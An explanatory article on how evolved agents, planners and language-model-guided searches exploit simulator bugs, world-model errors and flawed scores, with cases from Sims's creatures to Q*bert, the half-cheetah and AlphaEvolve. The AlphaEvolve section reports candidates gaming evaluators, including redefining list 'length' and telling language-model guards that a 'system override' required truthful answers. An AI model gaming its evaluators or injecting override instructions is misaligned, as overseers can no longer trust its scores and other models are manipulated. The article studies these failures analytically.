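# How planners and evolved agents exploit simulator bugs and world-model errors through sequences of actions

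## Simulators, learned models and the methods that search them

In research on programs that learn or evolve their behavior, an exploit is behavior that scores highly because of a flaw in a simulator or learned model, rather than because the program did the intended task. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a program to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The program sometimes finished the first level in a way that stopped the game from moving on to the second, but it kept scoring points. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such cases, reports that the state-of-the-art score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

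Planners and evolutionary methods try many behaviors, keep those that score well and try again. They usually test these behaviors in a simulator that people wrote or a model fitted to data. Where the simulator or model is wrong, the search can settle on behavior that scores well because of the error. Several fields encountered this problem independently and gave it different names. Roboticists call it the sim-to-real gap, while researchers who plan with learned models call it planner overfitting or model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats these as overlapping ideas.

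### States, actions and returns

Planners and evolved controllers can be described in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

A state is a description of the world at one moment, complete enough that also knowing the past wouldn't improve a prediction of what comes next. For a legged robot, it might include the angle and speed of every joint. An action is what the program does in one time step, such as the torque it applies at each joint. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A trajectory generated by a simulator or a learned model is called a rollout.

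At each step the program receives a reward, r, and the return is the sum of those rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Values close to 1 are common in practice, and any value below 1 keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite over an endless task, as long as the rewards are bounded (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook).

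The discount factor γ determines the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is also the return from a reward of 1 at every step forever. It equals 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards lose value gradually the further away they are, without a sharp cutoff at this horizon. A reward 50 steps away keeps about half a percent of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 60 percent at γ = 0.99. Many planners instead use a hard cutoff, adding up rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignoring everything after that. In both cases, the "planning horizon" is how many steps ahead an action's consequences count.

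### Two stand-ins for the world

A physics engine is a program that computes how bodies move. The laws of motion give the rate at which the state is changing at any instant, but in most cases nobody can solve the resulting equations exactly, so the engine advances the world in small time steps. The simplest recipe is the Euler method:

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + Δt · h(x(t), t)

Here x is the state, h is its rate of change and Δt is the length of the step. The Euler method treats the rate of change at the start of the step as constant until the end. The error in a single step is of order Δt², and these errors can add up over a long trajectory. In one of the practice equations that Gammelli and colleagues set, the solution starts at 1 and should reach about 118 after ten units of time, but the Euler method with steps of 0.5 gives about 56. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method reduces the error per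 step to order Δt⁵, but it computes the rate of change four times per step instead of once.

A physics engine for solid bodies must also check whether two bodies overlap and, if so, push them apart. It checks only at its time steps, so it misses any collision that would have happened between steps. Planners and evolved agents can exploit both numerical errors and mishandled collisions. A video game is simpler in this respect because its code advances the state frame by frame according to rules its designers chose, but the code can still differ from what they intended.

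A world model replaces a simulator's hand-written laws with a neural network trained on recorded transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the state that followed, and the network learns to predict the third from the first two. Training usually minimizes the error on one-step predictions. To produce a whole rollout, the program feeds each predicted state back into the network as the next input.

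*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual loop. The program first collects data by taking random actions. It then fits the model to the data, searches for behavior that earns a high return according to the model, carries out that behavior in the actual environment, adds the new transitions to the data and fits the model again. The model is fitted only to data from states that earlier behavior reached, but the behavior that the search prefers may lead to other states, a problem known as distribution shift.

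The "real" environment in this research is often a simulator. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested their planner only on simulated bodies, most of them in the physics engine MuJoCo. A learned model can therefore mispredict the simulator, and even one that predicts it accurately can be wrong about the physical world.

### Three ways to search

**Evolution.** An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selects, copies and varies candidate solutions. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) kept a population of several hundred creatures made of blocks. The computer tested each one on a task such as swimming or walking and selected the best performers. It then copied, combined and randomly mutated their genes to make the next population. The genes coded for the body and the controller, so the search could change both.

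An evolution strategy is a leaner relative that searches only over the parameters of a controller. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used one for their Atari experiments, with a neural network of about 1.7 million parameters that turned screen images into joystick movements. One round went as follows:

1. Make 798 variants of the current network by adding random noise to its parameters.
2. Let each variant play one episode and record its game score.
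3. Sort the variants by score, keep the best 50 and average their parameters, with more weight on the better ones.
4. Take that average as the new current network and start again.

This procedure uses only a single score from the end of each episode, which could last up to 25,000 steps, and it does not discount later points. The weights depend only on rank, so a variant that beats the others by a million points has no more influence on the average than one that beats them by ten.

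**Planning.** A planner does not need a finished policy. It looks for a good sequence of actions from the state it is in now. Model predictive control is the practice of planning several steps ahead, executing only the first action and then planning again from wherever that action led. Inside it, many systems use the cross-entropy method to find the sequence:

1. Draw a batch of random action sequences, each as long as the planning horizon.
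2. Run every sequence through the model and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the small share of sequences with the highest totals.
4. Compute the mean and the spread of those sequences at each time step, draw a new batch around them, and repeat for a few rounds.
5. Execute the first action of the resulting plan, observe the state that follows, and return to step 1.

PETS, the planner that Zhang and colleagues studied, scores each action sequence with an ensemble of networks trained on the same task. It picks one network, simulates the sequence in it and sums the rewards, then repeats this and averages the totals across the ensemble.

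Replanning gives some protection, because the planner observes the actual state after every action and can drop a plan that has gone wrong. But if the model wrongly predicts a large reward at step 20, that prediction has already influenced the choice of action at step 1. The method also scores each sequence only by its total predicted reward, so it does not separately evaluate whether any single action is sensible.

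**Reinforcement learning.** Here the program does keep a policy and improves it from experience. One family of methods, policy optimization, runs the current policy, collects trajectories and shifts the policy's parameters along this gradient:

∇V = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ]

V is the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives the action taken at step t, and R(τ) is the return of the whole trajectory. In this basic form, R(τ) multiplies every term in the sum, so a trajectory with a high return makes all its actions more likely, including those that did not contribute to it.

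Q-learning estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of each action in each state. After every transition, it moves that estimate toward r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A reward at the end of a long chain of actions first raises the estimate for the last action. Later updates carry the value back along the chain, multiplying it by γ at each step.

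Either method can learn from a simulator, in which case the program may need no model of its own. It can also learn from the predictions of a world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the example of the Dreamer systems, which train their policies entirely on such predictions. The calculations are the same in both cases, but the next state and the reward come from different sources, and nothing in either the state or the reward shows whether it is correct.

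The search budget is the number of candidate behaviors that a search tries. It is measured in episodes for the evolution strategy (798 per round), in sampled action sequences for the cross-entropy method, and usually in episodes or steps of experience for reinforcement learning. The budget is separate from the horizon, since a planner can try a million sequences of five actions or ten sequences of a thousand.

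### Bad scores, simulator bugs and model errors

A high score without the intended result can have three different causes, and anecdotes often run them together.

The score may be badly chosen even when the physics is correct. Lehman and colleagues recount that when Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over, as a real tower would, and so turned the energy of their height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. To fix this, Sims first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's center of mass stopped sinking, and only then began scoring.

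Fixing one flaw in a score can expose another. Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping and scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some creatures' scores improved almost tenfold. These creatures were long poles with a heavy head that kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air without jumping.

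A simulator bug differs from a badly chosen score because the score may be reasonable while the simulated result is wrong. For example, height is a fair measure of jumping, but if an error in the collision code throws a creature upward, the simulated height is false. Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes puts badly chosen scores under "misspecified fitness functions" and simulator bugs under "unintended debugging". They think badly chosen scores are probably the more common surprise, but this is a judgment from experience. They asked researchers for surprising stories and picked 32 of the 90 submissions, so the collection shows that both problems occur but not how often.

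A world-model error, like a simulator bug, concerns what happens next and not the program's goal. It comes from the data and the fitting instead of a programmer's code, and it can move or vanish when researchers retrain the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact condition for model exploitation. There must be two policies, A and B, such that A has the higher expected return under the true transitions and B has the higher expected return under the model's. An error in the size of a return matters only if it reverses the order of two policies, because a search uses that order to decide which one to keep. The same paper defines reward hacking as the matching reversal between two reward functions when the transitions stay fixed. The falling creatures are examples of reward hacking, so they are not exploits in the sense defined at the start.

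The formal condition compares any two transition models, so it applies equally when one is a hand-written simulator and the other is the physical world. In practice, the causes differ most in whether the false gain carries over from the world model to the simulator, and from the simulator to the physical world. The table assumes that researchers fitted the world model to data from a simulator, which itself represents a physical system.

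| Cause | In the world model | In the simulator | In the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model error | High score | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Simulator bug | High score, if the model has picked up the bug from the data | High score | Gain disappears |
| Badly chosen score | High score | High score | High score, task still not done |

The table also suggests a test: running the same behavior in the next column to the right shows whether its gain depended on the stand-in. If the behavior keeps its score in every column, the problem is probably the score itself. For a video game, the test stops at the middle column because the game doesn't stand in for anything else. The game did award the Q\*bert points, and the behavior is an exploit only because the designers meant the level to end.

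Wrong transitions and wrong rewards are less distinct mathematically than the table suggests. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever wrong transitions reverse the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would also reverse it under the true transitions. The converse is false. Suppose the reward depends only on which of two buttons the program presses, and one policy always presses the first button while the other always presses the second. Wrong transitions then cannot change the reward either policy receives, but swapping the rewards for the buttons still reverses the policies' ranking.

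## How physics-engine flaws turn into reward

A real body speeds up only if something supplies the energy, but arithmetic errors in a physics engine can add energy that has no source. Many exploits by simulated creatures are movements that trigger these errors, and the added energy raises their scores for speed or height. Other exploits rely on numbers outside the range the programmer planned for, or on a physical rule missing from the code.

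### Energy from integration errors

Lehman and colleagues recount that when Sims first tried to evolve swimming creatures, his simulator used the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A weight on a spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency in radians per second, so that one full swing takes 2π/ω seconds. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, and the energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). In reality E never changes. One Euler step of size h gives:

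x₁ = x₀ + h·v₀

v₁ = v₀ − h·ω²·x₀

Putting these into the formula for energy produces two cross terms, −hω²x₀v₀ and +hω²x₀v₀, which cancel. What remains is:

E₁ = (1 + h²ω²) · E₀

Every step therefore adds energy, wherever the weight is in its swing. In a plot of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle, but an Euler step moves along a straight line that touches the circle and so always ends outside it. The gain depends on the square of the frequency. With steps of 0.01 seconds:

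| Angular frequency ω | Energy gained per step | Steps to double | Simulated time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | about 6,900 | 69 seconds |
| 10 | 1% | about 70 | 0.7 seconds |
| 50 | 25% | about 3 | 0.03 seconds |

A slow paddling motion at ω = 1 would gain about 10 percent over a creature's ten simulated seconds, which a researcher could easily overlook.

If drag from the water gives the weight an acceleration of −c·v, the weight's energy changes by an average factor of 1 − hc + h²ω² per step. The motion dies away when hω² is less than c and grows when it is greater. With c = 1 and h = 0.01, movements slower than ω = 10 lose energy to the water, as they should, but faster ones gain it. The engine can therefore look correct in every test that uses ordinary movements.

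Small parts suit this exploit because a muscle can reverse them quickly. In the system Sims eventually published, a joint's maximum strength depended on the cross-section of the larger of the two parts it connected, so a small block on a large body had a strong muscle and little mass to move. If the earlier version had the same rule, that rule would have favored this kind of twitching. The creatures were not free springs, and Lehman and colleagues give no figures for the energy they gained, so the calculation explains the mechanism but not the creatures' actual speeds.

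The direction of the error matters as well as its size. Sims's published simulator used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with an adaptive step size. For the spring at ω = 50 and h = 0.01, a fourth-order Runge–Kutta step loses about 0.02 percent of the energy, while an Euler step gains 25 percent. Implicit Euler, which uses the rate of change at the end of the step, divides the energy by 1 + h²ω², whereas ordinary Euler multiplies it by that factor. The two errors are about equally large, but implicit Euler's slows swimmers down, so a search for fast ones would not benefit from it. In a task that rewards coming to rest, the same unphysical energy loss would improve the score.

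### Energy from collisions

Many engines keep bodies out of the ground with a stiff virtual spring, which pushes back harder the deeper a body sinks. A real spring slows a landing body as it compresses, and returns at most the energy the body put in. In a simulation, the body may be just above the ground at one time step and well below it at the next. A body falling at speed v can sink to a depth of v·h, where h is the length of the time step, before the spring applies any force.

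At that depth, a spring of stiffness k holds ½k(vh)² of energy, although the body did no work to compress it. The spring then pushes the body out and gives it that energy. Compared with the energy of the fall, ½mv², the surplus can be as large as:

½k(vh)² / ½mv² = kh²/m = h²ω²

Here ω = √(k/m) is the frequency at which the body would bounce on the spring. The expression is the same as the one for the gain from an Euler step. A time step ten times as long allows a surplus a hundred times as large. Engines usually damp contacts, which removes some or all of the surplus. The exploit works where the time step is too long for the damping to remove all of it.

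Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step with a rule of thumb, taking shorter steps for robots with more cells on the assumption that they were less stable. According to Lehman and colleagues, some robots evolved bodies of only a few cells and so received a long time step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps without the engine detecting a collision. The corrective force pushed the cells up, they sank again, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the ground. Cheney's team had to add damping, require a minimum body size and change how the simulator set its time step.

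In most simulators, the time step h is a fixed setting that the search cannot change. Cheney's rule made h depend on the robot's body, which the search could change, so selecting for speed also favored bodies that the engine simulated inaccurately. A researcher could test the engine on a large robot and find no errors.

Collision code can also fail at particular points of contact. Sims's jumping creatures evolved to strike the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, which triggered an error that threw them into the air. The simulator he later published guarded against several similar faults. It shortened a time step when bodies overlapped by more than a set tolerance, and it gave a score of zero to creatures that started with overlapping parts it could not separate.

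More recent engines have similar weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in MuJoCo and published in 2020. A team of hiders and a team of seekers learned by reinforcement learning in a space with movable blocks, walls and ramps. The seekers learned to climb over walls with the ramps. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach. This error helped the hiders by depriving their opponents of a useful tool, not by giving the hiders energy.

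The survey *Physical AI* (2026) names several physics-engine errors: overlapping bodies, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. Which of these an optimizer can find depends on the engine's time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and constraint softness. Soft contacts can also produce false success that looks normal to someone watching the simulation. For example, a simulated part can slide into a tight slot where the real part would jam.

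### Numbers out of range and missing rules

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. The plane hooks onto a cable, and the system brakes it by applying pressure to two drums attached to the cable. Controllers scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

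In Feldt's simulator, some controllers produced a force so large that the calculation for the hook overflowed and returned zero. Overflow happens when a result does not fit in the fixed amount of memory a computer reserves for a number, and the value can then wrap around. For example, an unsigned 16-bit counter holds values up to 65,535, and adding one to that gives zero. Because zero force meant no stress, a brake that would have torn the aircraft apart received a perfect score.

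As the force rises from a gentle level, the score gets worse until the number overflows, when it suddenly becomes perfect. A search that improved a gentle brake in small steps would have had to accept worse and worse scores before reaching this false solution. The solutions appeared quickly, which suggests that some of the early controllers were already past the limit. Overflow can also follow a long sequence of movements, as in the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

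William Punch and a group of physicists ran into a related problem when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find a new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the search minimized the energy the model calculated by putting all the atoms at the same point in space.

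Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, but a model only has to be accurate at the distances its users care about. If it wrongly assigns a low energy to two atoms in the same place, putting sixty atoms there repeats the error for each of their 1,770 pairs. The physicists changed the model to rule this out and ran the search again. The new results also had very low energy but violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

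In one respect, this case belongs with the simulator bugs, because the physicists wanted low energy and the energy model misidentified which arrangements had it. Lehman and colleagues classify it as a case of a badly chosen score, since the energy model was the score.

In *NERO*, a 2005 video game, players train a squad of robots that evolve while the game runs. Players put up walls so that the robots will learn to go around them. During development, the robots instead kept evolving an odd wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine the game ran on. Other Torque games had the same bug, but a human player would have had little reason to try that movement.

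Some flaws are physical limits that the simulator leaves out. In the first version of the hide-and-seek game, the floor had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backward forever while holding it between themselves and the seekers. Later, with walls around the space, the seekers learned to "surf." They brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climbed the ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because, as Dharna and colleagues report, the game let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. A real person standing on a crate could not move it across the floor by running, because running requires pushing against the ground.

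### Searches guided by language models

Newer evolutionary systems use a language model in place of random mutation. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the language model reads some of the better candidate programs and writes altered versions, and a separate program, the evaluator, runs and scores each one. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon," in which it exploited weaknesses in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

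Like physics engines, several of the evaluators approximated something continuous with a finite number of checks, which is an engine's main weakness. The first problem the team tried was to find a function f that keeps the integral of f(x)·f(x+t) large, relative to the square of the integral of |f|, for every shift t between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically and allowed any function, and AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score.

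Numerical integration estimates an integral from a function's values at selected points. If the function has a narrow spike between two points, the method can miss it and give too small a result. If the spike falls on a sample point, the method can treat it as much wider than it is and give too large a result. Similarly, a simulated body can pass through a wall between two time steps if the physics engine checks for collisions only at each step.

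In another problem, Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex that is not equidistant from any four others. In a counterexample, every vertex would be equidistant from four others. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made their distances from any other point practically identical. This closely resembles the carbon-atom case, although the two search methods were decades apart. Georgiev and colleagues changed the score so that the error grew as the polygon's shortest side shrank. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex was equidistant from three others, but none in which every vertex had four.

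The team took similar precautions in other problems before any cheating occurred. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie within a cube of side 100, because nearly parallel cylinders could have allowed solutions that relied on small numerical errors. In a problem about points in the plane, they rejected arrangements where two points nearly coincided or three nearly lay on a line.

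Programs that write code can also change what is being measured. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that such exploits were a common cause of failed experiments.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* quotes a user who said that the system had defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. An evaluator that checked the length of such a list would get whatever value the program's own code returned.

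Georgiev and colleagues used language models to play the characters in a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one answers truthfully only about a particular door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should win $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 across all 36 arrangements of guards and doors because the cheap language model playing the guards made mistakes on the convoluted questions. Later versions outscored this correct strategy in the flawed simulation, earning the full $110, by telling the guard that a system override required it to speak truthfully.

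In its notes from this run, AlphaEvolve described the guards' poor reasoning as the bottleneck and proposed "prompt injection," or planting instructions that override the ones a model already has. Random mutation has to produce an exploit by chance before selection can favor it, whereas a language model can sometimes describe the flaw and write a candidate to exploit it.

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a similar search using an actual physics simulator. The goal was to find arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy over a day than a flat panel. A language model wrote programs that generated shapes, and the simulator modeled the sun's path over Boston on June 21. Every six minutes of simulated time, it traced rays from small sections of each panel toward the sun to check whether another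 panel blocked them.

The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat solar panel, with some panels floating in the air. The simulator modeled light but not weight, so panels could float and let sunlight pass underneath. The researchers added a check that every panel was connected to the ground through other panels. The next search produced stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimeter across. At that scale, the simulator's intersection test failed to register solid surfaces, so one panel cast no shadow on another, and the second could collect the same light again.

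After Brenner and colleagues closed these loopholes, the gains were much smaller. The search found a shape that collected 2.9 percent more energy than the best earlier design they used for comparison, an open cube with the same panel area. The optics code came from a 2012 study, and the team had corrected several small errors in it before they began. But the floating panels and the slivers exposed problems that ordinary human designs had never triggered.

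### Which exploits need a sequence

Some of these exploits depend on a series of actions, while others are already complete in a single object or number.

| Exploit | Does it need a sequence? |
|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Yes. Each step adds a little energy, and the gains compound. |
| Self-colliding jumpers | A short one. The creature must bring two corners together, and one faulty contact then throws it upward. |
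| Vibrating soft robots | Yes. The body sets the time step, but movement comes from repeated sinking and rebounding. |
| Aircraft brake | No long sequence. One sufficiently large force causes the overflow. |
| Carbon atoms | No. The arrangement is static. |
| Wall-climbing robots | Yes. The robots climb by wiggling continuously. |
| Ramp pushed through a wall | Yes. The hider must move the ramp to a corner and push at the right angle. |
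| Box surfing | Yes. The seeker must bring the box, climb the ramp and jump before it can ride. |
| Irregular functions and clustered points | No. The evaluator misjudges a fixed mathematical object. |
| Floating panels and slivers | No. The simulator misjudges a fixed shape as the sun moves. |

Almost all the exploits that need a sequence of actions come from simulated bodies. The mathematical and solar searches produced static exploits because they were looking for static things. Their candidates had no actions to plan, so a longer planning horizon could not have helped these searches, although trying more candidates could have.

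One of AlphaEvolve's problems, the moving sofa problem, did involve a sequence. The goal is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor, and Georgiev and colleagues also tried a three-dimensional version with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path made up of small shifts and rotations, and the evaluator computed the largest sofa that could follow it. If the evaluator had checked only the positions listed in the path, a sofa could have cut through a wall while moving from one to the next. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve still found a three-dimensional sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. A search over sequences can therefore produce a real improvement under a strict evaluator, but the result does not show how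 often the search would have exploited the flaw if the team had not prevented it.

### What collections of anecdotes can establish

Most of the older cases come from the 2018 collection of 32 selected stories, which its organizers described as "greatest hits". The collection doesn't show how often exploits occur, because nobody recorded how many runs had none.

Stories also reached the organizers only if a researcher noticed the exploit, worked out its cause, remembered it and thought it worth sending in. Creatures that shoot into the air are easy to notice, but one that gains 5 percent in speed from a rounding error may just look like a good swimmer, so the collection probably overrepresents dramatic failures. Sims released a video of "bloopers" from his experiments that shows unexpected ways of cheating, but it doesn't give a count of ordinary runs either.

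The 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues has the same limitation. It presents 26 selected anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. These extend the evidence to reinforcement learning and language models, but combining them with the earlier 32 would still not give a rate.

A few accounts contain hints about how often searches find such flaws. Lehman and colleagues say that the *NERO* robots "consistently" evolved the wall-climbing wiggle, and Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve "always eventually" found a way to cheat on the integration problem. These remarks suggest that some flaws are easy to find when a search runs for long enough. To measure how easy, researchers would have to run many independent searches on the same flawed simulator, record how many candidates each one tried, and count both the searches that found the flaw and those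 that never did.

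## Exploits built from individually ordinary actions

In many of the cases above, no single action would have looked strange. The hiders moved a ramp through a wall with the same kind of push that moved ramps everywhere else. A sequence exploit is an exploit that meets three conditions:

1. Every action is within the limits that the simulator sets.
2. Every action is common in normal behavior.
3. The gain depends on order, so the same actions in a different order would usually earn nothing extra.

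Feldt's aircraft brake fails the second condition, because its perfect score came from one enormous force.

A sequence of ordinary actions can produce a false gain through setup or repetition. In a setup, the actions bring the system to a state that the code handles wrongly, and another ordinary action then triggers the error, usually in a single badly wrong step. Sims's jumping creatures had to bring two corners together before the collision code could throw them upward. In a repetition, each cycle of actions has a small effect, and the effects accumulate over what may be thousands of almost correct steps. Sims's twitching swimmers gained energy this way.

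### Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its color, and the player completes a level by changing every cube while avoiding enemies. The evolution strategy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used found two ways to keep scoring without reaching the second level.

In one exploit, the agent gathers some points, then stops clearing cubes and lets an enemy approach. When the enemy is right next to it, the agent jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows it over the edge and dies. The agent collects points for the kill and repeats the sequence.

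Two accounts of this trick disagree about whether the agent loses a life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that it loses one with each jump, but that the kill brings enough points to earn a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that, because of a known bug, the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. If the first account is right, the game is following its rules and the flaw is that they reward the kill too generously, whereas the second account implies an error in the code. In both accounts the order of actions matters, because jumping off with no enemy nearby earns nothing.

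The other solution produced the score of nearly a million. When the agent completes the first level, the cubes start to blink, and the agent hops among them, apparently at random, while its score climbs until the episode ends. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolls over many times. The exploit has two stages, a setup that puts the game into the blinking state and a long repetition of hops that collects the points.

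Lehman and colleagues say the agent triggers the bug by solving the level "in a specific sequence." Neither they nor Chrabaszcz and colleagues identify which jumps matter, and both groups say they don't know why the game fails to advance. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said the behavior "certainly doesn't look right," but he wasn't familiar with the code of the version the researchers used.

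The trigger seems delicate. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had one trained network play 30 games that differed only in how long the agent did nothing at the start, up to 30 steps. It scored low in 22 of them. A short wait is harmless in itself, but it probably changes where the enemies are when the agent later jumps. Some of the low-scoring games may have gone wrong for other reasons, such as an early death. A cleaner test would replay a successful game with two of its jumps swapped, but neither paper reports one.

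Each training run took ten hours on 400 processors. Chrabaszcz and colleagues label this "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed about half as long. They tried six versions of the method, which differed in how many of the best variants it averaged, and ran each version three times. They give full figures only for the version that averaged 50:

| Training run | Average Q\*bert score over 30 games | Standard deviation |
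|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,094 |

The best run's figures are consistent with about eight games near 970,000 points and 22 near 6,500, so probably no game scored near the average. One of these three runs therefore seems to have found the blinking-cube bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say how many of the other runs found it, or how many found the trick with the enemy. The networks they saved within the first two hours of training averaged 8,000 points or less.

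### The cartwheeling half-cheetah

The half-cheetah is a standard test robot in MuJoCo. It has a flat body that moves in a vertical plane, and a program controls it by applying torques at six joints. The reward is mainly forward speed. Zhang and colleagues used it to study how much PETS's performance depends on its settings.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a method for planning with neural networks when data are scarce. It uses an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Their predictions tend to differ more where there are fewer data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, so it can also represent randomness in the environment.

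PETS tests each sequence of actions on 20 copies of the current state, advancing each copy by sampling from the networks' predictions. With the expert's settings for the half-cheetah, it looked 30 steps ahead and tried 500 sequences in each of five rounds of the cross-entropy method, or 2,500 for every action. Chua and colleagues found that it needed an eighth as much experience on this task as Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method that does not use a world model.

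Zhang and colleagues replaced the expert with an automatic search over eight settings. Three, including the learning rate, controlled how the networks trained, and five controlled the planner. Population-based training, the tuning method that produced the highest scores on the half-cheetah, ran 40 copies of PETS side by side. Every five episodes, it replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best fifth, usually with slightly changed settings. The new copies also inherited the recorded data, so a useful movement one copy had found could spread to the others. Without the inherited data, scores fell by 75 percent in the experiment that tuned the networks' training.

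The tuning searched for versions of PETS that scored well in MuJoCo, and each version searched for actions that scored well in its learned model. The reported returns came from MuJoCo, so errors in the learned model cannot explain them.

The best tuned agents reached returns about ten times as high as those of agents with the expert's settings. The top five reached around 50,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps, which puts the expert's settings at roughly 5,000. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the planner with random search or a more cautious version of population-based training, most agents that did not learn to roll ended up at around 10,000. By these rough figures, better running doubled the return, and rolling accounted for the rest of the gain.

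In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and chain cartwheels together, building up far more speed than it could by running. Falling over is normally a failure on this task, and some of the worst agents did little else, so a fall was useful only when the right torques followed it.

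The cautious tuning method provides some evidence for this explanation. It periodically compared the current agents with the best ones from earlier in training and replaced the current agents that were doing badly. This removed agents that had begun to stumble before they could learn to roll. Zhang and colleagues report that the whole population reliably learned to run fast and no agents learned to cartwheel when they tuned the planner's settings.

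The cartwheel is separate from the numerical failure that followed it. The task does not forbid rolling. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that the v3 half-cheetah, the version that Zhang and colleagues used, has no condition that ends an episode early. An upside-down cheetah therefore keeps earning reward as long as it moves forward. To the extent that the simulated physics is right, the cartwheel results from a badly chosen score, as with the creatures that fell over instead of walking.

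It is less clear how accurate the physics is. The simulator limits the torque at each joint but not the energy that builds up over many steps. A motor's work is its torque multiplied by the angle the joint turns through, so a permitted torque can add energy in every cartwheel. Zhang and colleagues call the result a bug in the environment that lets the agent's speed grow without limit. Repeating the same torques with a much shorter time step would show how much of the speed came from numerical error, but they don't report doing this.

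Some agents eventually went so fast that MuJoCo failed with an overflow error. Lambert and colleagues quote a typical warning, issued 40.42 seconds into the simulation, for an acceleration that was infinite, huge or not a number. These agents earned their high returns before the overflow, which stopped their training, whereas in Feldt's aircraft brake the overflow itself produced the perfect score. Because the planner looked at most 60 steps ahead, it was choosing torques for their near-term effect on speed, and the overflow was probably a by-product.

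The ensemble could not have prevented this. The planner can use disagreement among the networks to detect movements that the model has little data on. But cartwheels really do earn high rewards in MuJoCo, and the networks would have learned to predict them as an agent recorded more. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning the networks' training helped the half-cheetah more than tuning the planner. A better world model can make it easier to exploit the simulator that supplied the data.

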